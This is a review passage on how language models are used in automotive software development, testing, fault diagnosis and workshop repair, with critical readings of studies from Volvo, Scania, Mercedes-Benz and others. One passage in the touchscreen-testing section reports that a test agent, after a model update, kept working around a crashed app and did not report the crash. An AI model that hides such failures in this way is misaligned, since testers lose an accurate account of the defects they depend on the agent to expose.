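Seven smaller models that can run locally produced no sensible code even with the template, and Pavel and colleagues conclude that such models are unsuitable for domain-specific tasks they were not trained on. That conclusion seems too broad, because a small local model in Kirchner and Knoll's study produced working cruise control when given a clear interface and more rounds of feedback.

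### From a regulation to a simulated test

Language models can also write the files that set up a simulation. In *Are requirements really all you need?*, Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn written requirements into configuration files for the CARLA simulator. The files specify the car's sensors, the test situation and the measurements used to decide whether the car passes. The requirements for the tests came from UN Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking.

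The researchers divided requirements into three kinds by how much work the translation takes. A direct requirement, such as a camera's field of view in degrees, only needs copying. An indirect one needs a conversion, such as turning a rate of 10 pictures per second into an interval of 0.1 seconds. An abstract one depends on other information. If a camera sits 1 metre behind the front of a car that is 5.5 metres long, the model needs the car's length and the fact that CARLA measures from the middle of the car to place the camera at 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 metres.

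The table shows how often GPT-4o got a whole file right on the first attempt. Lebioda and colleagues ran the sensor task 50 times per prompt and the other tasks 20 times.

| Task | Plain prompt | Prompt with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the car | 0% | 80% |
| Test set-up with a slower car ahead | 0% | 65% |
| Test set-up with a crossing pedestrian | 0% | 0% |
| Measurements that decide the result | 45% | 100% |

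In the sensor task, the files generated with the plain prompt passed 81% of the individual checks, but every file contained at least one error. The worked examples covered the two requirements that had failed most often, so GPT-4o got 80% of the files fully correct after somebody had found its mistakes and explained how to avoid them. When the researchers shuffled the requirements, so that those about one camera were no longer together, the share of fully correct files dropped from 80% to 10%.

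For the test set-ups, GPT-4o first filled in what it could and then wrote a Python function to position the cars and pedestrians. When calculating the starting distance for the test with a slower car ahead, it often left out either a two-second interval or the distance the car needs to get up to speed. If the gap is closing at 40 km/h, leaving out the two seconds puts the cars 22 metres too close together at the start. The simulation would still run and give a result, but the test would not be the one the regulation prescribes.

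The pedestrian test is harder because the car and the pedestrian have to reach the same point at the right time. When given an example, GPT-4o wrote valid Python in 70% of the runs, but none of the files was fully correct. Lebioda and colleagues did not send the errors back for repair. A repair loop like the one for cruise control might have fixed some of them, but it would have needed a check that could detect a wrong starting distance.

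### Coding rules

Compliance with coding rules is the simplest check to automate. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, which are numbers used to detect whether data has changed in transmission. He asked for full compliance with MISRA C++, then checked the code against the 2008 rules with PC-lint Plus, a commercial tool.

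None of the programs complied. DeepSeek's had 13 violations, ChatGPT's 18, Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67. The most common violation, with 44 cases, was letting the compiler silently convert a signed number, which can be negative, to an unsigned one.

These counts are a poor basis for ranking the chatbots. DeepSeek had the fewest violations, but its code did not build. The chatbots also chose different checksum methods, so the counts come from different programs. And 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line listing eight bytes of test data, because the checker counted several of the bytes under two rules.

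One of ChatGPT's violations was in the checksum calculation. The code shifted a 16-bit number to the left. C++ widens such a number before shifting it, and the rule requires the result to be converted back to 16 bits immediately, which the code did not do. When Umer gave ChatGPT the line, the rule and the surrounding function, it added the missing conversion. The original prompt had asked for compliance in general, so specific feedback from a checker seems more useful than a general instruction, although one repaired line does not show how often this works.

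Human-written code also breaks coding rules, and a lower violation count is weak evidence of better code. In Amilon and colleagues' tests, a gearbox module written by Scania's engineers had six violations of rules that MISRA C classes as required, four of them for missing braces. They attribute such violations to Scania's own adaptations of the rules. At AUMOVIO, Zinovyeva and colleagues found that generated C had fewer rule violations than production code, partly because their checkers count a violation when a function relies on a check made elsewhere.

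### Current models on embedded code

*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test of recent models. Its 5,142 tasks come from embedded software, meaning software built into devices such as cars and industrial machines. They cover the application layer, which is above the code that controls the hardware directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the six models tested.

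The results for state machines are the most relevant to the truck modules. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when something happens. The steering-fluid warning works much like one because it turns on only after the sensor has measured a low level for long enough, and turns off only after enough normal readings. Ten of the 12 developers Huang and colleagues interviewed called state machines a core part of their daily work.

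The models did reasonably well at turning a written description into a state diagram, but clearly worse at turning the diagram into working code. This is a problem for methods that rely on engineers approving a diagram before a language model writes the code, because a correct diagram does not ensure a correct program. A conventional code generator could instead translate the diagram into code by fixed rules. The benchmark has only 80 state-machine tasks, so small differences between models' scores on these tasks mean little.

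For ordinary code generation, the lines around the missing code helped the models most consistently. Similarly, in the wiper experiment, a template helped more than a list of signals alone.

The models also had to move code from one embedded operating system to another, as a company might do when it changes its hardware platform. The pass rate depended heavily on the direction of the move, and averaged only 17% from Huawei's HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, an open-source system for small devices. Many of the failed translations called functions that exist on the new system but handle parameters or return values differently there, so the code can look right to a reviewer who knows only the old system.

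## Automating vehicle software tests

In *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Group reported that language models could completely take over one vehicle software testing job. Their system, SPAPI-Tester, reads the documents, writes and runs the tests, and reports the failures.

### A web server in a truck

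The software under test, SPAPI, is a web server inside Volvo's trucks. Apps use its application programming interfaces (APIs) to read or change the vehicle's state. For example, `/speed` returns the truck's speed, and `/climate` changes the cabin's climate settings. The server does little more than translate each attribute in a request into a CAN signal and exchange that signal with the ECU that handles it.

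Testing the server still took two to three engineers working full time. For each new API, they read the specification, looked up the matching CAN signals and vehicle states, chose test values, wrote the tests, added them to a nightly suite and investigated the failures. Their test rig used a program called the virtual vehicle, which keeps all the vehicle states in one table so that a tester can set any state or see what has changed.

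Looking up the information took judgement because separate teams develop the server, the vehicle systems and the virtual vehicle, and their documents don't match. One document has "standard" where another has "STD", or "AutoStart" where another has "AutoLaunch", and units differ too. An alarm that is active in the API may be active, ringing or snoozed in the CAN signal.

### From ECONOMY to a finished test

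Suppose a tester wants to check that an app can switch the air conditioning to economy mode. The API specification has an attribute `acMode` with two values, STANDARD and ECONOMY. The CAN documentation has a third value, TURBO, and may represent ECONOMY as 1, while the virtual vehicle's table may represent it as 2.

To test writing, the tester sends `acMode: ECONOMY` to the server and checks that the value in the virtual vehicle has become 2. To test reading, the tester sets that value to 2 and checks that the server returns `ECONOMY`. A tester who expected 1 instead of 2 would report a fault in a working server.

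SPAPI-Tester keeps the steps of the manual process and uses a language model for those that need judgement. It calls the model six times: once to read the specification, four times to match attributes and values across the documents, and once to choose test values. If an answer has the wrong format, the tool repeats the call. Conventional code inserts the values into a prepared test template, runs the test on the rig and writes the report. The model can therefore pick the wrong signal, but it can't write a badly constructed test program.

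### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tried four models. The table shows the share of 41 APIs that passed all their generated tests, and how the generated tests for 12 APIs compared with tests written by vehicle experts.

| Model | Verified APIs that passed | Coverage of expert tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 73% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 79% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 81% | 98% |
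| GPT-4o | 98% | 85% | 97% |

The 41 APIs were already in use and verified, so any failure meant the test was wrong. The pass rate therefore measures how often the tests avoided false alarms, and a test that checked nothing would also pass. Coverage was lower mainly because some specifications omit an attribute's unit or type. The tool skips these attributes and lists them in its report.

The researchers measured fault detection on another 109 APIs that were still in development. Vehicle experts had labelled 38 of them as faulty. SPAPI-Tester detected all 38 and raised four false alarms. The tool covers at most 85% of the expert tests, but it could still detect every faulty API because a single failed test is enough for an API to count as faulty. The experts may also have missed faults in poorly documented attributes, which the tool skips.

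The most convincing result comes from 193 new, unverified APIs, for which the tool reported 23 failures. The developers confirmed that 22 were real faults in the server, and the other came from a misreading of the documentation. Wang and colleagues do not report a separate check of the APIs that passed, so the number of missed faults is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also had two engineers write tests for the 12 APIs by hand. The engineers covered 82% of the expert tests, slightly less than GPT-4o and slightly more than the other models. One engineer's tests passed on only 10 of the APIs and the other's on 11, partly because the engineers confused similarly named attributes such as `reducedWeeklyRestsForCurrentWeek` and `regularWeeklyRestsForCurrentWeek`. The researchers compare the engineers' average pass rate of 87.5% with the tool's 93% to 98%, but the tool's figures come from the set of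 41 APIs, so the rates are not directly comparable.

With GPT-3.5, the tool generated the tests for one API in 11 seconds. Three senior engineers and a technical lead estimated that writing them by hand takes about two hours for most APIs. Running the tests takes another 45 seconds, and a faster model would not shorten this because much of it is spent setting up the rig. By that estimate, engineers would need about 386 hours to write tests for the 193 new APIs, while the tool could generate and run them in about three hours, not counting the time people spend reading its reports.

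### How complete the automation is

Wang and colleagues conclude that SPAPI-Tester has effectively replaced a process that takes two to three full-time engineers. The tool runs from specification to report without human help, but someone still has to investigate the failures and supply the missing documentation for the skipped attributes.

The tool also doesn't always skip an attribute when it should. When a specification gave no unit for battery power, the models used watts instead of kilowatts, and the tests failed. All four models made errors of this kind. Someone can notice and investigate a false alarm, but if the server's programmer had made the same mistake, the test would have passed despite the error.

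Making the tool more cautious means it finds fewer matches. In an experiment on attributes with several possible counterparts, the strictest instructions raised precision to up to 100%, but the models found fewer than 20% of the matches. With the most relaxed instructions, they found nearly 90%, but with lower precision.

In *Polymer*, Parthasarathy, Yu and Barr (2025) give a more modest account of the same tool. The tool took two months to build, and Volvo was deploying it after a successful pilot. They write that the "coordination burden remains largely intact" because people from different teams still have to agree on what the specifications mean. They leave open how a company should validate an automated process like this one.

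Wang and colleagues attribute their success to the kind of work they automated. The process already consisted of separate steps that needed judgement but not creativity, and engineers can check the model's answer at each step without evaluating the whole system. The server also has very little logic of its own, so the expected result of a test follows from the documents once somebody has matched them. They estimate that adapting the tool to another manufacturer would take about one working day, but have not tried it. *APITestGenie* (2026), developed with an automotive partner, starts from business requirements as well as API specifications, and up to 89% of its test scripts were valid.

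Language models have also been used to write the server. *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports generating 192 API endpoints that use 776 CAN signals. Each API took under seven minutes to develop, compared with about five hours for developers using GitHub Copilot. The system accepts code if it passes tests generated from the same documents as the code. A misreading, such as confusing watts with kilowatts, could therefore appear in both the code and the tests and go undetected. A tester who read the documents independently might have noticed it.

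### Tests on a touchscreen

Volvo has had less success with tests that require navigating a user interface. In *Build or Adopt?*, Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that test the infotainment system by following instructions, such as to open the climate app and turn the floor air on and off. The agent looks at the screen and a list of its elements, taps the screen and checks the result.

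The agents completed 55% to 61% of their runs on 66 tasks derived from Volvo's tests. A run can fail because the app has a defect or because the agent made a mistake, so testers review screenshots and logs to find out which. The study's models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better.

The study mainly compared Volvo's own agent software with two general-purpose products, Claude Code and OpenCode. When they used the same model, their success rates on Volvo's tests did not differ significantly. The general-purpose products cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much to run per test, but Khoee and colleagues calculate that using them would lower the total monthly cost of a nightly test suite by 3% to 66%. That saving depends on maintenance falling from half of one engineer's time to a tenth.

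One tester said that after a model update, the agent kept trying to complete its task when the app had crashed, instead of reporting the crash. Working around obstacles is useful in an assistant, but it can hide the defects a test is meant to expose.

### Choosing which faults to inject

Tests like these check whether software works while the rest of the system is working. To test safety mechanisms, which have to work when something breaks, ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, in which engineers deliberately disturb a signal and watch how the system reacts. They have to choose the type of fault, such as a frozen or delayed signal, and where and when to inject it.

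Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, had language models choose where to inject faults based on written safety requirements. The models first classified 134 requirements, of which 97 were about sensors and 37 about actuators, the parts that carry out commands. GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 88% and an accuracy of 90%. Answering "sensor" every time would have been 72% accurate. For each sensor requirement, the models then picked one or two sensors to disturb from a list of five. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 97.5%, and phi-4, a small model that can run locally, had 96.6%.

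The second task covers only part of test generation. For each requirement, the model returns a list of sensors, each marked 0 or 1. One example requirement begins "In case of uncertainty in the vehicle velocity data", and the correct answer is the vehicle speed sensor. The output doesn't specify the type of fault, and the test engineer decides when the fault occurs.

A fault-injection test can miss a safety violation if it injects the fault during only part of a drive. On a hardware-in-the-loop rig with a simulated petrol engine, Abboush and colleagues delayed the signal from the accelerator pedal. The system tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated enough to violate a safety requirement.

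The rig experiments show that the chosen faults can run on real equipment and cause violations. The study did not compare the model's choices with an engineer's or with random selection, so it doesn't show whether the model chooses better. *FaultGene* (2026) applies language models to fault tests for automated driving systems, also on hardware-in-the-loop rigs.

### From requirements to a test in a car

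*Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the path from requirement to test. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, worked on a system that detects a child left in a parked car. If the driver does not respond to a notification, the system escalates through steps that include sounding the horn, adjusting the air conditioning and finally calling emergency services.

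The researchers described this behaviour in 36 requirements and a flowchart. GPT-5 turned them into scenarios in Gherkin, a notation for describing a starting situation, an event and the expected result in nearly ordinary English. Another model matched the scenarios to signals in the Vehicle Signal Specification, and GPT-4.1 wrote the Python test scripts. People reviewed the output at each stage.

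Of the 36 requirements, 32 became executable scenarios without changes. The other four needed adjustments, mostly because they were vague about an edge case or did not list all the alternatives in an "or" condition. "Executable" here means that the scenario runs without errors, though the test may not catch a fault.

Finding the right signals was harder, as it had been in the earlier wiper experiment. When GPT-4o-mini chose from a shortlist of 16 signals, it found all four correct ones and chose no wrong ones. With the full catalogue of 982, it found two of the four and chose four wrong ones. A search step therefore has to narrow the catalogue before the model chooses.

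GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all wrote correct scripts within three attempts for scenarios that had one or two requirements, but only GPT-4.1 did so for scenarios that had three.

The review times show the remaining work better than the 89% success rate does. People needed 1 to 5 minutes per requirement to check the Gherkin text, 1 to 3 minutes per scenario for the signals, and 5 to 20 minutes per scenario to adapt and check the code. That is probably faster than writing everything by hand, but Zyberaj and colleagues did not measure how long that takes.

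The researchers ran one scenario, the air-conditioning stage, first in simulation and then in a production vehicle. A device in a child seat played recorded crying and vibrated. The test script triggered the intervention, and the cabin temperature rose from 18 °C to 22 °C. Moving the test from the simulation to the car required only new connection settings, which helps a company that tests the same function in several places.

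The researchers tested a prototype function that they had written by hand, with just enough logic for this scenario. They did not insert faults into it to see whether the test would fail, and they list this as future work. Because the test has only ever passed, there is little evidence that it can detect faults.

### Tests that combine requirements

Req2Road needed human help with a few dozen requirements, and a typical project has hundreds or thousands. Giving a model one requirement at a time hides the connections between requirements, but all of them together may be too long for it to read at once. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (Ayman, Sedik and colleagues, 2026), from the company CairoMotive, divides the requirements into groups with similar meanings. A language model summarises each group, writes tests for the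 individual requirements, and then writes integration tests that each cover at least two requirements from the same group.

For example, one requirement for an automated parking system calls for escalating warnings as the car gets closer to an object. Another gives collision avoidance priority over completing the parking manoeuvre. In the integration test, an object approaches during a manoeuvre, and the test checks that the system issues the right warnings and stops parking. A second test combines a speed requirement with a language requirement by checking that the display responds within 200 milliseconds in every available language.

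For the parking system's 171 requirements, the method produced 609 test specifications, compared with 462 when it wrote only individual tests. Adding a second kind of test always increases the total, but Ayman and colleagues present such increases as better integration coverage. They did not run any of the tests to see whether the extra ones found faults. Across seven datasets, the integration tests covered from 20% to 85% of the requirements. An automatic checker flagged about 9% of the integration tests for content that the requirements did not support, such as an invented number.

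Grouping requirements by meaning can also miss important connections. Scania's brake lights, for example, depend on the supply voltage, but a requirement about lights and one about voltage may use different words. If they end up in separate groups, no integration test will combine them, because each test draws on a single group.

### Deciding whether to release

After the tests have run, a release manager has to decide whether the software is good enough to move to the next stage. At Volvo, release managers depended on a few analysts to extract the relevant results from a large database. In *GoNoGo*, Khoee, Yu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that answers questions such as which functions fail most often in a given release candidate. The manager still makes the decision. The assistant uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide each question into steps and write Python code that runs on the test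 data.

Even simple questions about test results can be easy to get wrong, because a test that did not fail may not have passed either. It may not apply or may never have run. An assistant that counted it as a pass would make the release look better than it is. GoNoGo's prompt includes such details, along with worked examples. In an evaluation with 50 questions, GoNoGo answered 11 correctly without examples and 45 with three. Those 45 included all 32 of the simpler questions but only 13 of the 18 harder ones, for which Khoee and colleagues recommend human help. Pilot users reported saving about two hours per person on each decision.

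*GateLens* (Khoee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that first translates each question into relational algebra, a formal notation for operations on tables such as filtering, grouping and joining. Engineers can check this translation before they trust the result. With GPT-4o, GateLens answered all 50 prepared questions correctly, but its F1 score on 244 real questions from the company's logs was 83.5%. An earlier system that relied on worked examples scored 70.6%.

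The detailed results imply that GateLens answered 198 questions correctly and 32 wrongly, and failed to answer 14. The earlier system answered 155 correctly and 40 wrongly, and left 49 unanswered. Most of the improvement came from answering more questions. About one in seven of the answers GateLens gave was still wrong, so a release manager would still need to check them.

Some of GateLens's wrong answers are easy to spot. When asked for the latest software baseline on one truck, it returned the right value 132 times instead of once. Errors are harder to spot when users have a particular test environment or period in mind but don't mention it, because the resulting table can look plausible while counting the wrong tests. Such omissions were a common cause of errors in a pilot with 60 to 80 users. Khoee and colleagues report that the system still cut analysis time by more than 80%, even counting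 the time engineers spent checking its answers.

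## Diagnosing faults on test rigs and in workshops

Before a vehicle goes on sale, test engineers look for the causes of failed tests in recordings from hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rigs, often comparing them with a recording of the same drive without the fault. Workshop technicians have limited time to diagnose a broken-down car from the customer's complaint and some stored fault codes. Most published measurements concern test rigs, while most products on sale are for workshops.

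### Turning sensor traces into text

Monitoring tools on a test rig can report that a signal has crossed a limit, but the fault may be elsewhere. A wrong accelerator-pedal reading, for example, can change the throttle position, then the engine torque and then the speed. Language models handle long series of raw numbers poorly, so researchers summarise the recording first.

*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) starts with recordings that violate a safety requirement. Software cuts each recording into overlapping windows of about ten seconds. For signals such as engine speed, throttle position and torque, it calculates the mean, minimum, maximum, range and largest jump between samples, as well as the correlation between pairs of signals. A window's summary might include an average throttle position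 of 40% and a correlation of only 0.1 between throttle and torque. More throttle normally means more torque, so such a low correlation suggests a fault. The model picks one of six faults from each window's summary, and a majority vote over the windows gives the diagnosis for the recording.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models and tested them on 38 recordings from a simulated petrol engine. They injected the faults themselves by adding noise or a constant offset to signals, or by multiplying signals by a wrong factor (a gain fault).

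| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Correct recordings, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 31 (81.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 29 (76.3%) |
| Mistral | 7 | 4 (10.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 31 (81.6%) |

Mistral did worse than guessing, which would be right one time in six. It gave most recordings the same label, probably because its training failed to converge or because the software could not read its answers. Abboush and colleagues conclude that diagnostic quality does not depend on model size, but they used different training settings for each model, and their test is too small to establish this. With 38 recordings, a score of 81.6% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 91%. The result does show that a model small enough for one modest graphics card can usefully sort recordings, so a company could keep them in-house.

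The models had the most trouble telling apart two accelerator-pedal faults whose summaries were very similar. A larger model could not recover details left out of the summaries.

Abboush and colleagues also conclude that the models' explanations stayed plausible even when the label was wrong. But they had the models return only a label in the evaluation, so they have no explanation scores to support this conclusion.

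### An autoencoder that detects and a language model that explains

In July 2026 the same team had described a system that detects faults with a different kind of network, a denoising autoencoder (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026, *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation*). The autoencoder compresses a noisy signal and then tries to reconstruct the clean version. The team trained it only on healthy drives, so it reconstructs faulty signals badly, and a large reconstruction error indicates a fault. This method needs no labelled faults and can therefore also catch faults nobody expected. Its F1 score was 0.97 on a petrol engine and 0.98 on an electric powertrain.

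A language model then receives a summary of how the suspicious window differs from a healthy run of the same drive. It outputs a diagnosis, ranked alternatives, a confidence level and a short explanation. Without solved examples in the prompt, the best small model, Gemma 2 9B, correctly diagnosed 53% of the windows on the petrol engine and 45% on the electric powertrain. With examples, the best small models reached 79% and 96% respectively. The table shows the results of seven larger models with examples.

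| Driving scenario | Possible faults | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urban | 5 | 69% to 73% |
| Highway | 3 | 65% to 100% |
| Urban | 2 | 83% to 100% |

Abboush and colleagues attribute the lower non-urban scores to more variable driving. A simpler explanation is that the non-urban test had five possible faults instead of two or three. The test was also easier than it looks, because the examples and the test windows came from the same runs. The model was given labelled windows from seconds 15 to 25 of a run and then tested on the same fault between seconds 30 and 45. Abboush and colleagues acknowledge this and have yet to try the system on road tests or field data.

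A wrong label on a rig mostly wastes an engineer's time, because the engineer can repeat the test after a supposed fix and see whether the failure is gone. A fault that the autoencoder misses is more serious, because engineers may never look at that recording again and the defect could end up in every car of that model. On the electric powertrain, the autoencoder missed about 4% of the faulty data.

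### What the language model adds

Neither paper compares the language models with an ordinary classifier on the same recordings, although the August paper promises "strong deep-learning baselines". That paper cites an earlier classifier, built from neural networks and decision trees, that reached 99.43% accuracy on simultaneous sensor faults, but it was tested on different data, so the figures are not directly comparable. The two papers provide no evidence that language models are more accurate than ordinary classifiers.

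The researchers argue for language models mainly because they need fewer labelled examples and give reasons an engineer can check. The July system plausibly needs fewer labelled examples, because engineers might be able to add a new fault by adding examples to the prompt. But the August system needed fine-tuning on labelled recordings, as a classifier would.

A third system from the team, described in *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026), first uses conventional software to rank the possible fault locations, which may have left the language model little to do. The software measures how far each signal deviates from a healthy run, looks up similar past cases and consults a knowledge graph, a map of which signals belong to which component and how faults spread. The language model receives this ranking with the evidence, and gives its own ranking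 and an explanation.

The best models put the right location first for 90% of windows on the petrol engine and 94% on the electric vehicle. Voting over the windows gave the right answer for all 13 recordings. Ouarrad and colleagues do not report how often the right location was already first in the software's ranking. In one of their examples, the faulty engine-speed signal had an abnormality score of 20 and the next signal 4.5, so a rule that picked the most abnormal signal would have found the fault. Each recording contained a single gain fault. Recordings with several faults at once, or with a fault outside the list of candidates, would better test whether the language model's reasoning helps.

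The explanations in these examples mostly restate the evidence in the prompt. They can save an engineer from reading a table of deviations, but they are not an independent check on the diagnosis. None of the three papers measures whether the explanations help engineers work faster or make fewer mistakes.

### Finding the right test at Volvo Cars

An engineer has to know what a test was meant to check before investigating why it failed. *Smarter, not Bigger* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-GPT, an assistant at Volvo Cars that searches test cases and requirements but does not diagnose faults. If an engineer asks when the rear fog light should come on, HIL-GPT can answer that the light operates on the left side in a left-hand-drive car and cite the test.

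The team fine-tuned the small embedding model used for search. Each training example combined a question with the right test and a similar but wrong one. After fine-tuning, the model ranked the right test first for 60.7% of 2,172 questions, up from 50.7%. Without the wrong tests in the training data, the figure rose only to 55.8%. The assistant passes five results to the language model, so the language model may still receive the right test when it isn't ranked first.

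The largest of the three fine-tuned search models was the most accurate, at 63.3%. But fine-tuning it cost about $600, compared with $50 for the small model, and each search took 120 milliseconds instead of 15, so the small model was better value.

Ten engineers compared HIL-GPT's answers with those of GPT-4o-mini, which had no access to the documents, and preferred HIL-GPT in nine of ten sessions. The comparison favoured HIL-GPT because a general model has no information about Volvo's internal tests. A comparison with Volvo's existing search tools would have been more informative. Feng and colleagues hid which system had written each answer, but a reference to an internal test would have revealed it. HIL-GPT was slower, averaging 17.4 seconds per answer against 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

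### Faults that nobody injected

Testers who inject a fault know which signal they changed, how, and when, but a real fault may be intermittent, start in a part whose signals nobody recorded, or lie in the software's logic while every sensor works. The person who reports it may also be wrong about when it happened or what caused it.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 12 real incidents involving driverless mining trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. For each incident, the models had a short ticket, a recording of up to several gigabytes and the source code from before the fix. Conventional tools picked out the relevant data, and a language model condensed it into a timeline. Several agents then analysed the incident separately, each with a different method, and an explanation ranked higher if more than one agent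 had found it.

Only one agent saw the reporter's theory of the cause. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp after briefly exceeding a reduced speed limit, and the reporter blamed the speed control. The actual defect was that the extra speed had switched off the search for terrain the truck must not drive on. A single agent that read the full ticket followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. An agent that had not seen the theory found the defect, although the system ranked its explanation third. In another incident, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory found the right cause, so discarding such theories would also have been a mistake.

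The system identified the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model and tools. This difference could be due to chance. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the actual fix judged whether any of the top three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four. They did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the study does not show whether the extra agents explained failures better. Both engineers found that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents. Seegers and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system saves time in a live investigation.

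### What a trouble code tells a technician

In a workshop, diagnosis often starts with diagnostic trouble codes. Software in an ECU monitors signals and stores a code when it detects a condition such as a voltage outside its normal range. The data in *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (2024) contained 8,710 different codes, each combining the ECU's number, an error code and a byte with details of the fault. Some faults also turn on a warning lamp. According to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), red usually means the driver must stop immediately, while yellow means a severe fault that does not require an immediate stop.

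A fault code records what the monitor detected, which may be only a symptom. For example, a code for an implausible pressure reading does not show whether the fault is in the sensor, its wiring or something else. The technician has to rule out the causes one by one, which can take hours or even days, according to *autowerkstatt4null* (2026), a proposal for a workshop diagnostic system.

*修车诊断，能交给AI吗？* (董, 2026), a Chinese trade article on whether to entrust car diagnosis to AI, describes a two-year-old plug-in hybrid that sometimes fails to power up but may work after a restart. The cause could be a weak low-voltage battery, a loose contact in the high-voltage safety circuit, a wrong battery reading, an ECU that wakes at the wrong moment or a software bug. Each requires different tools. The article reports that 75% to 85% of cars are repaired correctly on the first visit. Its main source,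 Xu Jianhua, works for a company that sells a diagnostic assistant.

### Repair assistants on the market

Repair assistants typically combine trouble codes and the customer's description with manuals or past repairs to suggest causes and checks. In early 2023, Auto Service World's *Generative AI in The Aftermarket* asked ChatGPT about common codes and got answers that ranged from highly specific to "uselessly generic". Companies have since added their own repair data, but there is little independent evidence that their assistants find the right fault.

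The announcements mostly describe the size of the product or its database:

- FenderBender's *Repairify Leverages Generative AI for New asTech Insights* reports that Repairify built its product on data from more than 6 million repairs and 40 million trouble codes.
- THINKCAR's press release for its diagnostic agent, in LiveNews.co.nz's *THINKCAR Unveils Tyler as the Industry's First AI Diagnostic Agent* (2026), advertises 2.4 million users and more than 400,000 sessions a day, but gives no accuracy figure.
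- S&P Global (2026) describes assistants from Bosch and the Swedish parts distributor Meko that draw on past repairs, also without accuracy figures.

Tata Motors built ServiceSage, a vehicle diagnostics assistant that uses RAG and local models. MathWorks' *Tata Motors Accelerates Vehicle Diagnostics with LLM-Based Chat Assistant* reports faster repairs and more accurate diagnoses, but its list of results gives no figures for either. MathWorks supplied the development software and so has an interest in the result. In MathWorks' *TATA ServiceSage* (2024), a Tata employee introduced the assistant as a prototype.

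The vendor myKaarma reports in *AI-powered customer quiz streamlines dealership diagnostics before technicians start work* that its first 40 dealerships saved about 40 minutes per diagnostic repair order. Its tool sends customers questions about the problem before the technician starts. The saving is plausible because a good description can rule out some causes, but the figure comes from the seller and does not measure whether more cars were repaired correctly. Comparing first-visit repair rates with and without an assistant would measure that.

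### The cost of a wrong repair

A technician who follows a wrong suggestion may replace a working part, so the customer or the manufacturer pays for a repair that doesn't fix the fault. If the fault is intermittent, the repair can appear successful until the customer drives home. Mistakes with brakes, steering or high-voltage parts could injure someone. Xu argues that the workshop should therefore make the decisions and take responsibility for them, while the assistant only makes suggestions.

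Better repair records would help, although they can contain personal data. A record that a technician replaced the left front wheel-speed sensor in 1.5 hours is useful for billing but not for diagnosis. Xu gives an example of a better record, in which the brake warning lamp came on more often on bumpy roads, the sensor's signal dropped out above 40 km/h, and the fault did not return during a 30-kilometre test drive. A later search for the same symptoms could find that case.

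Rare faults and new vehicle models have few past cases to search. Xu expects AI to take over the common faults first and leave the hard ones to a few experts. He also worries that apprentices who always start from the system's three suggestions may never learn to think of others, and wants them to keep practising basic diagnosis without it.

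## Coding assistants and agents in working development teams

A coding tool that does well in a trial may be less useful to a team with deadlines, company rules and colleagues who have to review the code. By the start of 2026, some makers of embedded software were using language models in everyday development. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) reports on focus groups and brainstorming sessions with ten senior practitioners from four such companies, which work in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Sun and Staron list none as a carmaker, though some participants' examples came from automotive work.

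### What four embedded-software companies use and forbid

Developers at the energy-control company use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as an agent inside their code editor, and have custom agents for unit tests. The communications company often uses language models to generate test cases. The electronics company is moving towards a chain of agents that write, compile, test and deploy software, organised much like its human teams. One of its engineers noticed that a model "becomes much better" with access to the compiler. The research prototypes apply the same idea by sending compiler errors back to the model.

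The machinery company blocks external AI tools. A participant from the company said that a developer "cannot just take the code" from an assistant and has to rewrite it. Rewriting loses much of the time saved, but it makes the developer read the code. Several of the organisations require internal approval before generated code goes into production, and compliance staff often take part in the approval. Participants worried about who owns generated code and whether it violates a licence.

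Teams have also changed what they document and save. Developers add more structured comments so that a model can follow the code. They share one set of instructions for their prompts and keep it under version control. One participant's team had started saving every prompt it used for production code. Another participant wanted to store prompts and model versions but had no process for it.

These records matter because a company may have to maintain a product's software for ten years or more. An engineer at the electronics company pointed out that a team can archive an old compiler but not the language model, and outside vendors can change their models at any time. The team can still archive the generated code and rebuild the product from it, but it can't repeat the step from requirement to code. An auditor who asks where a function came from therefore has only the saved prompt and the review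 records.

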